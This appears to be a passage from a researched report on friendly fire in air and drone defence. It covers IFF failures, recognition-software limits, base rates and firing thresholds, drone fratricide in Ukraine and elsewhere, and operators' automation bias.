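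### Flight behaviour and return corridors

When an aircraft does not reply and no one has reported its position, a crew has to judge it by its speed, height and course. But a returning friendly aircraft can behave much like an attacker. The Tornado was descending towards its base, and the F/A-18s in the Red Sea were approaching the carrier, which was also the obvious target for a Houthi missile.

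When one friendly unit mistakenly targets another, the second can also mistake the first for an enemy. Government Executive reported in 2003 that in the third Patriot incident, the battery had targeted the F-16 before the pilot attacked it. The crew had reportedly left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and it had classified the F-16 as an enemy. If this early press account is right, the pilot was reacting to a real threat from a friendly weapon.

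Behaviour can also count in an aircraft's favour. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It was unclear from the first reports whether the jets had their IFF on. A former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that this should not have mattered, because an aircraft that is "just flying" shows no hostile intent. That rule is sensible for a fighter pilot who can watch another aircraft for a while, but it is harder to apply on a ship, where the crew may have only an approaching dot on a screen.

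Return corridors reduce the need to guess whether an aircraft is friendly. Planners agree on a route, a height and sometimes a time, and air-defence crews don't fire at anything that follows them. A corridor protects even an aircraft with a dead transponder, which is why the Defense Science Board wanted corridors in addition to repairs to Mode 4. But a damaged jet may be unable to reach the corridor, and a pilot avoiding enemy missiles may have to leave it. An enemy who learns the route can also use it.

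A corridor is also of little use unless the pilot and the air-defence crew have the same plan and the crew expects aircraft in the corridor. Government Executive reported that the Tornado had missed its cleared zone, but the RAF board later criticised the return procedures for not accounting for where the Patriots were. In the Red Sea, the night's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit involved, according to Air Force Times, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

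### Recognition from radar and images

Recognition software compares a radar echo or a picture with examples of known objects. It needs no cooperation from the object, so unlike IFF it can provide direct evidence of an enemy. But it recognises only the type of equipment, which identifies the side only if the two sides use different types. Iran does not fly the F-15E, so recognising one over Kuwait would have shown that it was not Iranian. Recognising a T-72 tank in Ukraine would not show which side it belonged to, because Russia and Ukraine both use it.

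Recent tests show that even recognising an object's type is difficult. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection software on military footage from France and Norway. The footage was not public, so none of the software could have trained on it. It showed people, cars, T-72s and other armoured vehicles, sometimes behind trees or in snow. The best model scored 29.3 percent on average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. No model reached 10 percent on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air.

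These scores are a poor guide to how well the best military systems perform, because the software was trained only on civilian pictures. Some errors were harmless, such as drawing a box around a tank but leaving out its gun barrel. The researchers concluded that developers still need military training data. However, the task was much easier than telling friend from enemy, because the researchers had merged all vehicles into one class. Labeling a T-72 and a family car "vehicle" counted as correct in both cases.

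Detection software works much better when its training pictures include some from the place where the weapon will be used. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) tested infrared vehicle detection from drones in two settings that were new to the software. Adding real infrared pictures from the new settings to the training data raised average precision by 16.7 and 26.7 points. Before a war, an army may have few infrared pictures of the places where it will fight, but ordinary colour pictures are much easier to get. Adding colour pictures converted to greyscale raised average precision by 8.5 and 8.1 points, which is about half of the improvement from real infrared pictures in one setting and less than a third in the other.

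Radar images have a similar problem. According to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), the statistics of images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from many echoes, are highly sensitive to the sensor, the resolution and the viewing angle. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on civilian ships. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats in images from one satellite system and tested them on images from another. One classifier got 64.5 percent of the ships right by labelling almost all of them as cargo. It recognised 99.76 percent of the cargo ships but no tankers or fishing boats. A high overall score can therefore hide complete failure on a rare class, such as the enemy in a campaign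 like Iraq in 2003.

A classifier may also meet a type it has never seen, such as an ally's new vehicle. Ideally, it would then indicate high uncertainty. Awais and colleagues tested this by leaving one kind of ship out of the training data and checking whether the classifier's uncertainty was higher for those ships. On their scale, 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. One common method, which runs the classifier several times and measures how much its results vary, scored about 49 to 52 percent. A method based on distance from the known examples scored 88 percent for tankers in one set of images but 48 percent in the other. Someone using that method in a new place would have no good way to know which result to expect.

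*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports better results for radar range profiles, which record how strongly a target reflects the signal at each point along the radar's line of sight. Under several kinds of jamming at once, the software correctly classified 96.29 percent of known targets and scored 90.53 percent at separating known targets from unknown ones. But the jamming was the same as in the study's other experiments, and a real enemy may use a kind the designers did not include.

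### Why most alarms can be false

Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 were shootdowns of friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent. But the coalition made about 41,000 flights, so only about one flight in 20,500 ended in a Patriot shootdown.

Any classifier can show a similar gap when enemies are rare. If one recognised every enemy missile and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 1,000, it would still produce about 41 false alarms over 41,000 flights. Adding the nine real missiles makes about 50 hostile labels, of which nine, or 18 percent, are correct. The earlier 18 percent measured something different, so the match is a coincidence.

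Assuming an error rate of one in 1,000 is also optimistic. *JointHRRP-Net* misclassified about 37 in 1,000 known targets, although such an error might only confuse one enemy type with another.

The imaginary classifier would look excellent in a test with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft, producing one false alarm and getting 99.9 percent of its hostile labels right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls it "label shift" when the proportions of the classes change but the objects in each class look the same as before. Label shift also fits the Defense Science Board's criticism of automatic operation in Iraq.

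The figure of 41 false alarms is based on the assumption that every flight came within range of a Patriot radar, but some certainly did not. The table shows how much the figure depends on this assumption.

| Friendly flights in coverage | False alarms | Real missiles | Hostile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

A single flight can pass several Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board estimated that with 60 Patriot units in the field, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If every observation carried a separate risk of one in 1,000, there would have been thousands of false alarms. But the risks are not separate, since a jet with a broken transponder will fail to reply to every battery it passes. Counting observations would therefore exaggerate the problem, though counting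 only flights is too simple.

IFF can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the crew considers firing only if a track is labeled hostile and does not reply to IFF, and that one friendly transponder in 20 fails. In the case with 41 false alarms, about two would remain, and nine of the 11 alarms left, or 82 percent, would be real missiles. If one transponder in four fails, about ten false alarms would remain, and only 47 percent of the alarms would be real. Both estimates assume that transponder failures and classification errors are unrelated. If the fault is in the weapon's own IFF set, as on the Gettysburg, every friendly aircraft may seem silent, in which case the check removes no false alarms.

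### How sure a crew must be before it fires

Whether an 18 percent chance of a real missile justifies firing depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, Lf the loss from hitting a friend, and Lm the loss from letting an enemy through. Firing is a mistake if the track is friendly, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × Lf. Holding fire is a mistake if the track is hostile, so its expected loss is p × Lm. Firing has the lower expected loss when

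(1 − p) × Lf < p × Lm

which rearranges to

p > Lf / (Lf + Lm)

Suppose the target is either a friendly jet with two people aboard or an enemy missile that would kill 20 people on the ground. If only lives count, Lf is 2, Lm is 20, and the threshold is 2/22, or about 9 percent. An alarm with an 18 percent chance of being real is well above that, so the crew should fire.

If the weapon followed this rule for all 50 alarms in the example, it would shoot down 41 friendly jets and kill 82 people. Holding fire every time would lead to 180 deaths. The first result is better by the formula's standard, but an air force would probably not keep flying under such a rule.

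The threshold falls further when the friendly system at risk is cheap. If a friendly drone is worth a hundredth of what an enemy drone could destroy, Lf is 0.01, Lm is 1, and the threshold is about 0.01. The crew should then fire at almost anything it cannot positively identify as friendly.

The formula assumes that interceptors always hit. If they sometimes miss but are equally likely to hit friends and enemies, the threshold stays the same. If they hit friendly jets 90 percent of the time and enemy missiles only 50 percent of the time, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.09 to about 0.15, because a mistaken shot is more likely to do harm than a correct shot is to prevent it.

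It also leaves out the option of waiting. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. Waiting is worthwhile when new evidence is likely to arrive while an interceptor can still work, so a crew with a minute to spare should often hold fire even if p is above the threshold.

The formula also leaves out what happens after the shot. An interceptor fired at a friend can't be used against the next missile. A force can also lose the use of its defences after a mistake, as when the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without permission after the second shootdown. If the cause is a fault that affects many aircraft, the mistake may happen again within moments; the Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets and targeted a third.

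The hardest quantity to obtain is p. If Lf and Lm are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the same hostile label would justify firing in the last row of the table but not in the first. The crew sees the same symbol on its screen in both cases. To tell which row applies, it would need to know how many friendly aircraft are in the area and whether its own IFF is working.

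## When the force's own drones are the victims

Engineers designed most identification equipment for crewed aircraft, which are expensive enough to justify a transponder and few enough for a headquarters to track. Small drones are cheap and numerous. According to Forsal, a Polish business news site, most drones at the front in Ukraine have no IFF. Units brought many of these designs into service quickly, modified them locally and fly them independently of any central system.

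Other evidence of a drone's identity is weaker too. Drones of different types often look alike, and neighbouring units may not know about each other's flights. Jamming can also send a friendly drone somewhere unexpected, including back over its own troops, where it behaves much like an enemy drone looking for a target.

### A Switchblade lost to its own side

In January 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare known as "Flash", published a video of a Ukrainian interceptor drone destroying one of Ukraine's own attack drones. The attack drone was a Switchblade 600, an American weapon that carries an anti-armour warhead and can fly for 40 minutes while an operator steers it. The interceptor's crew mistook it for a V2U, a simpler Russian attack drone with a similar outline.

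Beskrestnov later clarified, according to the Ukrainian news site Новини Донбасу, that a Ukrainian crew had launched the Switchblade at an important target, but Ukrainian jamming cut off their control of it. The drone flew back to a reserve point and began circling near Ukrainian positions. The monitoring system wrongly marked it as hostile, and interceptor drones brought it down.

Forsal blames the interceptor's operator for attacking without checking. Beskrestnov's more detailed account puts the decisive mistake earlier, in the monitoring system, so the interceptor crew was chasing a drone already labeled hostile. He adds that interceptor pilots have only seconds to identify a target, and their commanders demand immediate results. Both accounts may be right, since a quick look at the camera picture would have shown something like a V2U and seemed to confirm the label.

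Most of the equipment worked in this case. The jammers cut the control link, the Switchblade went to its reserve point instead of crashing, and the interceptors hit what their crews aimed at. A live position report would probably not have helped, because the same jamming could have blocked it. A transponder would have helped only if the jamming had not affected its frequency. The most robust safeguard would have been a message before launch giving both the route to the target and the reserve point, as long as it reached the people labelling tracks.

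Beskrestnov says that mistakes like this destroy Ukrainian drones worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The firing threshold is very low for cheap drones but much higher for drones this expensive. According to Forsal, the video first circulated as an example of a successful interception. Without the video, the crew that lost the Switchblade might have blamed Russia.

### Shooting, jamming and cutting cables

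Some friendly drones are lost more through a choice to target every drone than through a mistake. In Business Insider's *Soldiers in Ukraine panic and jam everything*, a Ukrainian drone operator describes frightened infantry who cannot tell whose drone is overhead and jam every frequency, which also disables their own side's drones. In interviews that Business Insider published in May 2026, summarised by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, soldiers said they sometimes had no choice but to shoot at any drone they saw, jam all the radio-controlled ones or cut the cables of the rest.

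The cables belong to fibre-optic drones, which a pilot steers through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone. These drones have no radio signal to jam, so they are safe from both friendly and enemy jamming. Soldiers cut the fibres with scissors, knives or their bare hands, and one said that everyone in his unit carried scissors to do this. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. If other units follow, friendly jamming should destroy fewer drones, but soldiers who are unsure about a drone will only be able to shoot it or cut its fibre.

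Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, said that if something looks like a drone and is flying towards you from less than 100 metres away, it may be better to shoot it down. At 72 km/h, a drone covers 100 metres in five seconds. That leaves a soldier little time to identify it, and waiting for better evidence could kill him.

Rozhkov also called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. This is plausible, but there is no count to support it, and UNIAN describes the number of Ukrainian drones lost this way as unclear. *Šokujúce priznanie ukrajinských vojakov*, a Slovak article from Topky, also reports that nobody knows the exact number, but it relies on UNIAN, so it is not independent confirmation. Rozhkov may have a commercial interest in the claim because he works in business development for a company that sells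 replacements, although the manufacturers saw little prospect of extra sales because Ukraine's defence budget has run out.

A reliable count would be hard to produce even if Ukraine wanted one. A pilot who loses the video feed often cannot tell whether Russian jamming, Ukrainian jamming or a bullet was responsible, and a soldier who cuts a fibre-optic cable may never learn whose drone it was attached to. Whoever did the counting would also have to decide whether to include friendly drones that soldiers shot "just in case". These losses fit the usual definition of fratricide poorly, because the soldier does not necessarily believe that the drone is hostile, but leaving them out would hide much of the problem.

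Cases in which a force knowingly shoots down its own drone do not belong in a count of fratricides. The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces* describes how Ukraine's air force destroyed one of its own large drones in 2023 after losing control of it over the capital. In 2024, a Russian fighter shot down an S-70, a fighter-sized Russian drone, over Ukrainian territory. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* notes that Russia had only a handful of them, which makes misidentification unlikely.

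Russian troops seem to have the same difficulty identifying drones. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* reports that mobile fire groups often do not know the flight paths of friendly drones, and that some soldiers pass off the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. UNITED24 Media is backed by the Ukrainian state and has an obvious interest in this story, but it cites The Moscow Times, and Ukrainians describe very similar coordination failures on their own side. If the rewards are real, Russian counts of enemy drones shot down would be too high and counts of friendly losses too low.

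Friendly fire seems to be less of a problem for ground robots. Oleh Fedoryshyn of DevDroid, a ground robot maker, told Business Insider that there had been "small accidents" but that he did not think soldiers were shooting at his company's robots deliberately. This may be because soldiers have more time to look at a slow vehicle on the ground.

### The frigate Hessen

Crews with better equipment and more time can still fire on friendly drones. On 27 February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which had just arrived in the Red Sea to protect merchant ships from Houthi attacks, fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9, a large surveillance and attack drone. Both missed, and the drone continued its mission. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German report that the MQ-9 was flying with its transponder off and that the frigate had asked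 nearby allies about it before firing.

The crew therefore seems to have checked with others, which the Patriot operators of 2003 mostly had not done. The check failed because the allies the crew asked either did not know about the drone or did not pass on what they knew. The Hessen belonged to an EU mission, and a separate American-led coalition was protecting the same shipping route. Asking one headquarters is not a reliable way to identify an aircraft that may be flying for another. US Central Command said it was investigating with the EU mission and working to keep their aircraft and ships safely apart.

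### The Texas laser

On Wednesday 25 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, near Fort Hancock, Texas, on the Mexican border. CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* gives that date. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) puts the incident on Thursday, which was probably only the day the agencies confirmed it.

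*Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that the drone was small and the weapon was a LOCUST laser. AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone* noted at the time that officials had not released the drone's type. Its size matters because CBP also flies large Reaper drones, which are much more likely than a small drone to carry a transponder.

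The most likely cause is that nobody had told the soldiers about the flight. The Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone* cites an anonymous Pentagon official, who said an initial assessment found that CBP had not notified the Defense Department. The official's account blames another agency, so it needs some caution. The joint statement from the Pentagon, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blamed nobody and said only that the drone had been "seemingly threatening" and in military airspace.

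The soldiers also had reason to expect hostile drones. Officials had told Congress that sensors detected more than 27,000 drones within 1,600 feet of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. Unlike in Iraq in 2003, an unknown aircraft on this border was much more likely to belong to a smuggler or a hobbyist than to the government, which made it easy to forget that some were the government's own. Two weeks earlier, CBP had fired a borrowed LOCUST at a supposed cartel drone that, according to several reports, was a Mylar balloon.

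Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both incidents together (Shepardson, 2026, *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*). The official response concentrated on the danger to passenger aircraft. In April the FAA and the Pentagon signed an agreement allowing the laser's use along the border, after tests in New Mexico satisfied the FAA that it did not endanger them. Reuters' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* describes no new way of identifying government drones. A CBP drone near the laser still depends on someone telling the laser crew that it is there.

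By September the laser was in use again. It had taken down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while the number of drones probing the border fell by 75 percent, according to military officials cited in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. These figures suggest that the weapon deters smugglers, but they don't measure how well its crews distinguish smugglers' drones from the government's.

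### What happened at Tower 22

The opposite mistake is to let an enemy drone through because it might be friendly. The attack on Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, at first looked like a clear example. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the living quarters there and killed three soldiers. The next day two anonymous officials said the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning to the base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

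Within about a week, officials gave a second explanation, saying that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*.

The final Army investigation supports neither version. Stars and Stripes (2025) based its account on the investigation report, which runs to more than 4,500 pages, though the Army withheld over half of them. At 5.30 a.m. the watch team saw an American drone finish its flight. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the team was watching the friendly drone land and had its main camera on it. The explosion came at 5.35. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft".

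The crew did not mistake the enemy drone for the friendly one. Members of the watch team told investigators they had seen two objects and judged them to be birds or too far away to matter. Their radar could not classify an object as a drone. The landing may have distracted them, and the attackers may have timed the strike to take advantage of that.

Tower 22 is therefore weak evidence that fear of hitting friendly drones leads to deaths. The base had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, only electronic systems that might disable one or throw it off course, so no one decided to hold fire in the usual sense. But the four minutes were long enough to order everyone to take cover. A crew that knows which friendly drones are in the air has reason to worry about any other object. The crew at Tower 22 apparently had that information but paid attention only to the drone it knew about.

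### Flight notices and Delta

The simplest remedy is to tell nearby units about a flight in advance. Ukrainian drone operators sometimes message neighbouring units to agree on a time and direction for safe passage, according to UNIAN. A notice needs no equipment on the drone and gives the enemy no signal to detect. This method fails when the drone leaves late or drifts off its route, or when the message does not reach a soldier who might shoot at it.

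The number of messages also grows quickly. If ten units in a sector each make 20 flights a day and notify the other nine about every flight, they will send 1,800 messages a day. Each unit will receive 180, which is more than soldiers under fire will read.

Ukraine hopes to replace some of this traffic with a shared map. Its defence ministry developed Delta, an online battle-management system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors. One layer is for tracking and managing Ukrainian drones, which UNIAN says could reduce friendly fire. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result, and Ukraine would struggle to measure any reduction without a count of losses.

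Delta should help interceptor crews and the people who label tracks more than it helps infantry, because a soldier with five seconds to decide cannot check a map. Delta also has to show nearly every friendly drone, or it may endanger those it leaves out. Suppose 50 Ukrainian and 50 Russian drones cross a sector, and Delta shows 40 of the Ukrainian ones. Of the 60 unlisted drones, 50 are Russian, so an unlisted drone has an 83 percent chance of being hostile, compared with 50 percent for any drone without the map. Delta would protect the 40 drones it shows, but it would give crews more reason to shoot at the other ten.

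### Fitting IFF to a small drone

Beskrestnov expects these incidents to become more frequent unless drones get reliable friend-or-foe identification. A small transponder could confirm that a drone is friendly even when it is off its planned route, which neither a notice nor a corridor can do.

Cost is one obstacle. Let C be the value of the drone, f the chance that friendly troops would shoot it down, r the share of those losses that a transponder would prevent, and t the price of the transponder. Fitting one saves money when

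f × r × C > t

Suppose friendly fire would destroy one drone in ten and a transponder would prevent half of those losses. The transponder would then be worth buying only if it cost less than 5% of the drone's price, which is $25 for a $500 drone and $10,000 for a $200,000 drone. On these assumptions, IFF is much easier to justify for something like a Switchblade than for the cheapest attack drones.

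The limit rises if C also includes the expected value of what the drone would have achieved. If a $500 drone has a one-in-five chance of destroying a $50,000 vehicle, C rises to $10,500 and the limit to $525. All of these figures are invented, and nobody has counted f, the most important one.

Weight matters most for the smallest drones, because a transponder and its power supply take up capacity that could carry explosive, a bigger battery or more fibre-optic cable. Soldiers on the ground would also need a device to query the transponder, and if they are jamming every frequency, they may block its reply.

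Capture is a bigger problem for drones than for jets, because attack drones routinely come down among enemy troops. If the enemy recovers a working identification code from the wreckage, it can make its own drones appear friendly until the code changes. Changing the code often shortens that period, but each change adds a risk that a friendly drone will take off with an old code.

Any reply is a radio signal that an enemy can detect. This would be a particular drawback for a fibre-optic drone, which otherwise sends no radio signal. The drone could instead send a short coded signal at intervals, without waiting for a question, so that soldiers would need only a receiver. But the enemy could detect that signal too, and could record and reuse it unless the code kept changing.

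### Automatic aim

Ukraine is also automating the weapons that shoot at drones. A new gun turret detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its path by itself, then the operator confirms the shot with one button. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* reported in May 2026 that more than ten units were using the turret and that combat use had confirmed it could find and shoot down enemy drones. This result covers detection and aim, but the operator still has to work out whose drone it is before pressing the button, because both sides fly fibre-optic drones.

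Interceptor drones with automatic terminal guidance raise a similar difficulty. The pilot chooses a target, and software steers the interceptor over the last stretch, so it can hit even if jamming cuts the link. But without the link, a pilot who notices a mistake cannot call off the attack. The software also makes the interceptor more likely to hit whatever the pilot chose, including a friendly drone. The MQ-9 in the Red Sea survived only because both of the Hessen's missiles missed.

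## The human operator as a check

Armed forces often defend automatic weapons by pointing out that a person must approve each attack or can stop it. That defence assumes the person will catch the machine's mistakes. Operators can do so in principle, because they may know things the weapon's computer does not, such as that a friendly drone took off ten minutes ago, but it is much harder to establish how often they do so in combat.

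How well an operator prevents attacks on friendly forces depends partly on whether the operator must approve an attack or can only stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon does not attack until an operator selects a target, so if the operator is confused or distracted and fails to act, a friendly aircraft is usually unharmed. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon attacks unless someone intervenes, so the same inaction allows a mistaken attack to proceed.

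### What it takes to catch a mistake

Suppose a weapon's computer has labelled a friendly jet as an enemy missile. To save the jet, the operator needs:

- Information that does not come from the same faulty track. A second screen that repeats the computer's label adds nothing, but a call from the jet's home base might.
- Some understanding of how the system goes wrong. Operators who believe it never confuses a jet with a missile have no reason to check.
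- Time to look, decide and act.
- Authority to hold fire, or to stop somebody else's attack, without first asking a headquarters.
- A working means of stopping the attack. Once a missile is in flight, this requires a link to it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could have held fire and had perhaps a minute to decide, but it had almost no independent information. A Ukrainian soldier who sees a drone 100 metres away can look at it directly but has about five seconds to decide.

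The value of the check depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the operator catches. Let e be the share of friendly aircraft that the machine mislabels as hostile, and c the share of those mistakes that the operator catches. The share of friendly aircraft that the weapon attacks is then

e × (1 − c)

If the machine mislabels one friend in 1,000 and the operator independently catches 90 percent of the errors, one friend in 10,000 is still mislabeled. If the operator usually agrees with the machine and catches only 10 percent, nine in 10,000 are, compared with ten if there were no operator. The last column of the table applies these rates to 41,000 flights, the coalition's total in Iraq in 2003, as if every flight passed the weapon once.

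| Errors the operator catches | Friends attacked per 10,000 | Friends attacked in 41,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4 |
| 59% | 4 | 17 |
| 10% | 9 | 37 |
| None | 10 | 41 |

The 59 percent row assumes that an operator meets each of the five conditions nine times in ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). One weak condition lowers the catch rate much further. If the operator has independent information only one time in five and meets the other four conditions nine times in ten, the rate falls to 13 percent. Even perfect training, time, authority and controls would then raise it only to 20 percent.

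The catch rate is also different from the operator's overall accuracy. In this example, an operator who agrees with every label correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft but catches none of the machine's mistakes.

Operators can also stop attacks that should go ahead. The earlier example had 41 false alarms and nine real missiles, with two people in each jet and 20 people in danger from each missile. A weapon that fires at all 50 kills 82 friendly airmen. An operator who catches 90 percent of the false alarms but wrongly stops 10 percent of the shots at real missiles reduces the expected deaths to about 26. If the operator wrongly stops half of those shots, expected deaths rise to about 98, which is worse than having no operator.

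Adding a second operator helps only if the two can make different mistakes. If each misses 10 percent of the errors independently, both will miss only 1 percent. If they read the same screen, the pair may miss nearly as many as one person. In the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, operators at three sites became more confident because they agreed.

### Why operators agree with the machine

Hawley argued that the Army had made its Patriot crews prone to automation bias, or uncritical trust in the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Approving an attack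 on a mislabelled jet is an error of commission. Letting an automatic attack continue because nothing on the screen looks wrong is closer to an error of omission.

Some of the best examples of inattentive operators come from outside the armed forces. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In the weeks before the crash, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, had tested the system and written that he drove past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He presumably knew its limits better than most customers. Knowing that a system can fail does not keep a person watching it, and a Patriot crew on a long shift faces the same problem because its job is equally dull.

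Automation can also leave people out of practice. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots stalled the aircraft amid so many alerts that they could hardly tell what was happening. The crash raised a concern that pilots who depend on automation lose the skills they need when it stops. Air-defence operators may have the same problem, because the tracks that the computer gets wrong are rare and the hardest to judge.

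Combat records usually can't show how often operators catch errors, but laboratory experiments can, because the experimenter knows which targets are friendly. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when neither was warranted.

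This counts against the idea that operators only need to understand the system's faults. An explanation can stop people from rejecting a good aid after one mistake, but it may also make a poor aid seem more acceptable. Students looking at pictures are also in a very different situation from a crew that expects a missile to hit it.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* came closer to combat conditions. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification aid, while wearing goggles that reduced their vision to different degrees. The aid was right either always or 60 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance if the only choices are friend and enemy. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had statistically significant effects. Each soldier completed every goggle condition, which makes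 the small sample more informative, but all 12 came from one military occupation. The result supports the fairly obvious idea that a soldier who cannot see well needs an aid that works. It does not show how soldiers behave with an aid that is right 999 times in 1,000.

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) is the clearest test of whether people should know how reliable an aid is. The simulated aid imitated IFF for infantry, so it could confirm a friend with a working transponder but labelled everyone else "unknown". Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot with and without the aid, at different levels of reliability, and the researchers told half of them how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who did not.

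Showing participants the aid's reliability improved their response bias, meaning how readily they shot. This does not mean they became better at identifying friendly forces. Their reliance on the aid was associated with their trust in it, but not with their beliefs about its reliability. Giving operators an accurate reliability figure is useful, but they will not automatically act on it.

The number may also be wrong for the place where the weapon is used, because a "hostile" label is right less often when more friendly aircraft are in the area. An operator who sees "90 percent" when the true figure is 18 percent would be better off seeing no number.

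In a newer experiment, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested confidence scores that were sometimes misleading. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each flew four missions in an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each mission had five tracks, which were either real targets or decoys. A cockpit tablet combined the uncrewed aircraft's sensor data into one score for each track, and under the rules, a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check a score by opening the data from each aircraft, but in some missions they had less time to do so because they also had to avoid hostile boats.

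Scielzo and Lin conclude that a running trust rating, which participants entered on a scale from one to five, is a useful measure of trust in automation. This finding does not show how often operators would catch the automation's errors in combat. Both researchers work for CAE, which sells military simulators and training, and the targets were decoys rather than friendly forces. Participants also had more reason to be suspicious than they would in service, because only nine of the 20 scores in the four missions were accurate and participants learned whether they had been right after attacking or classifying a track. A real operator may see thousands of correct labels before the first wrong one, and may never find out about some mistakes.

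### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis have very similar automatic modes, but the two services have trained their crews to use them differently. Kahn and colleagues use this comparison to argue that an organisation can create or reduce automation bias.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, which reinforced the trust that crews had learned in training. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. This does not fit Hawley's account of the F/A-18 incident, in which the batteries were in automatic mode, but the general point holds for the Tornado. The human approval step did not prevent the loss of that jet because the Patriot crew chose to fire.

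The Navy gave people a larger role. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can process a track manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The crew can also switch on automatic functions separately, so Aegis can send IFF queries automatically without also firing automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment could be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply.

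But the same manual also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule puts a friendly crew with a broken IFF set at risk. It shows that an organisation can teach people to doubt their equipment and still tell them to fire when it receives no correct reply.

Greater human control did not prevent the worst Aegis disaster. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The victims were civilians, so this was an unintended engagement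 but not fratricide. The crew's mistake was roughly the opposite of automation bias, because they did not take in the correct information the system showed them.

The formula above leaves such cases out, because it counts only mistakes that begin with the machine. Let h be the share of friends that people attack although the machine has not labelled them hostile. The total is then about

e × (1 − c) + h

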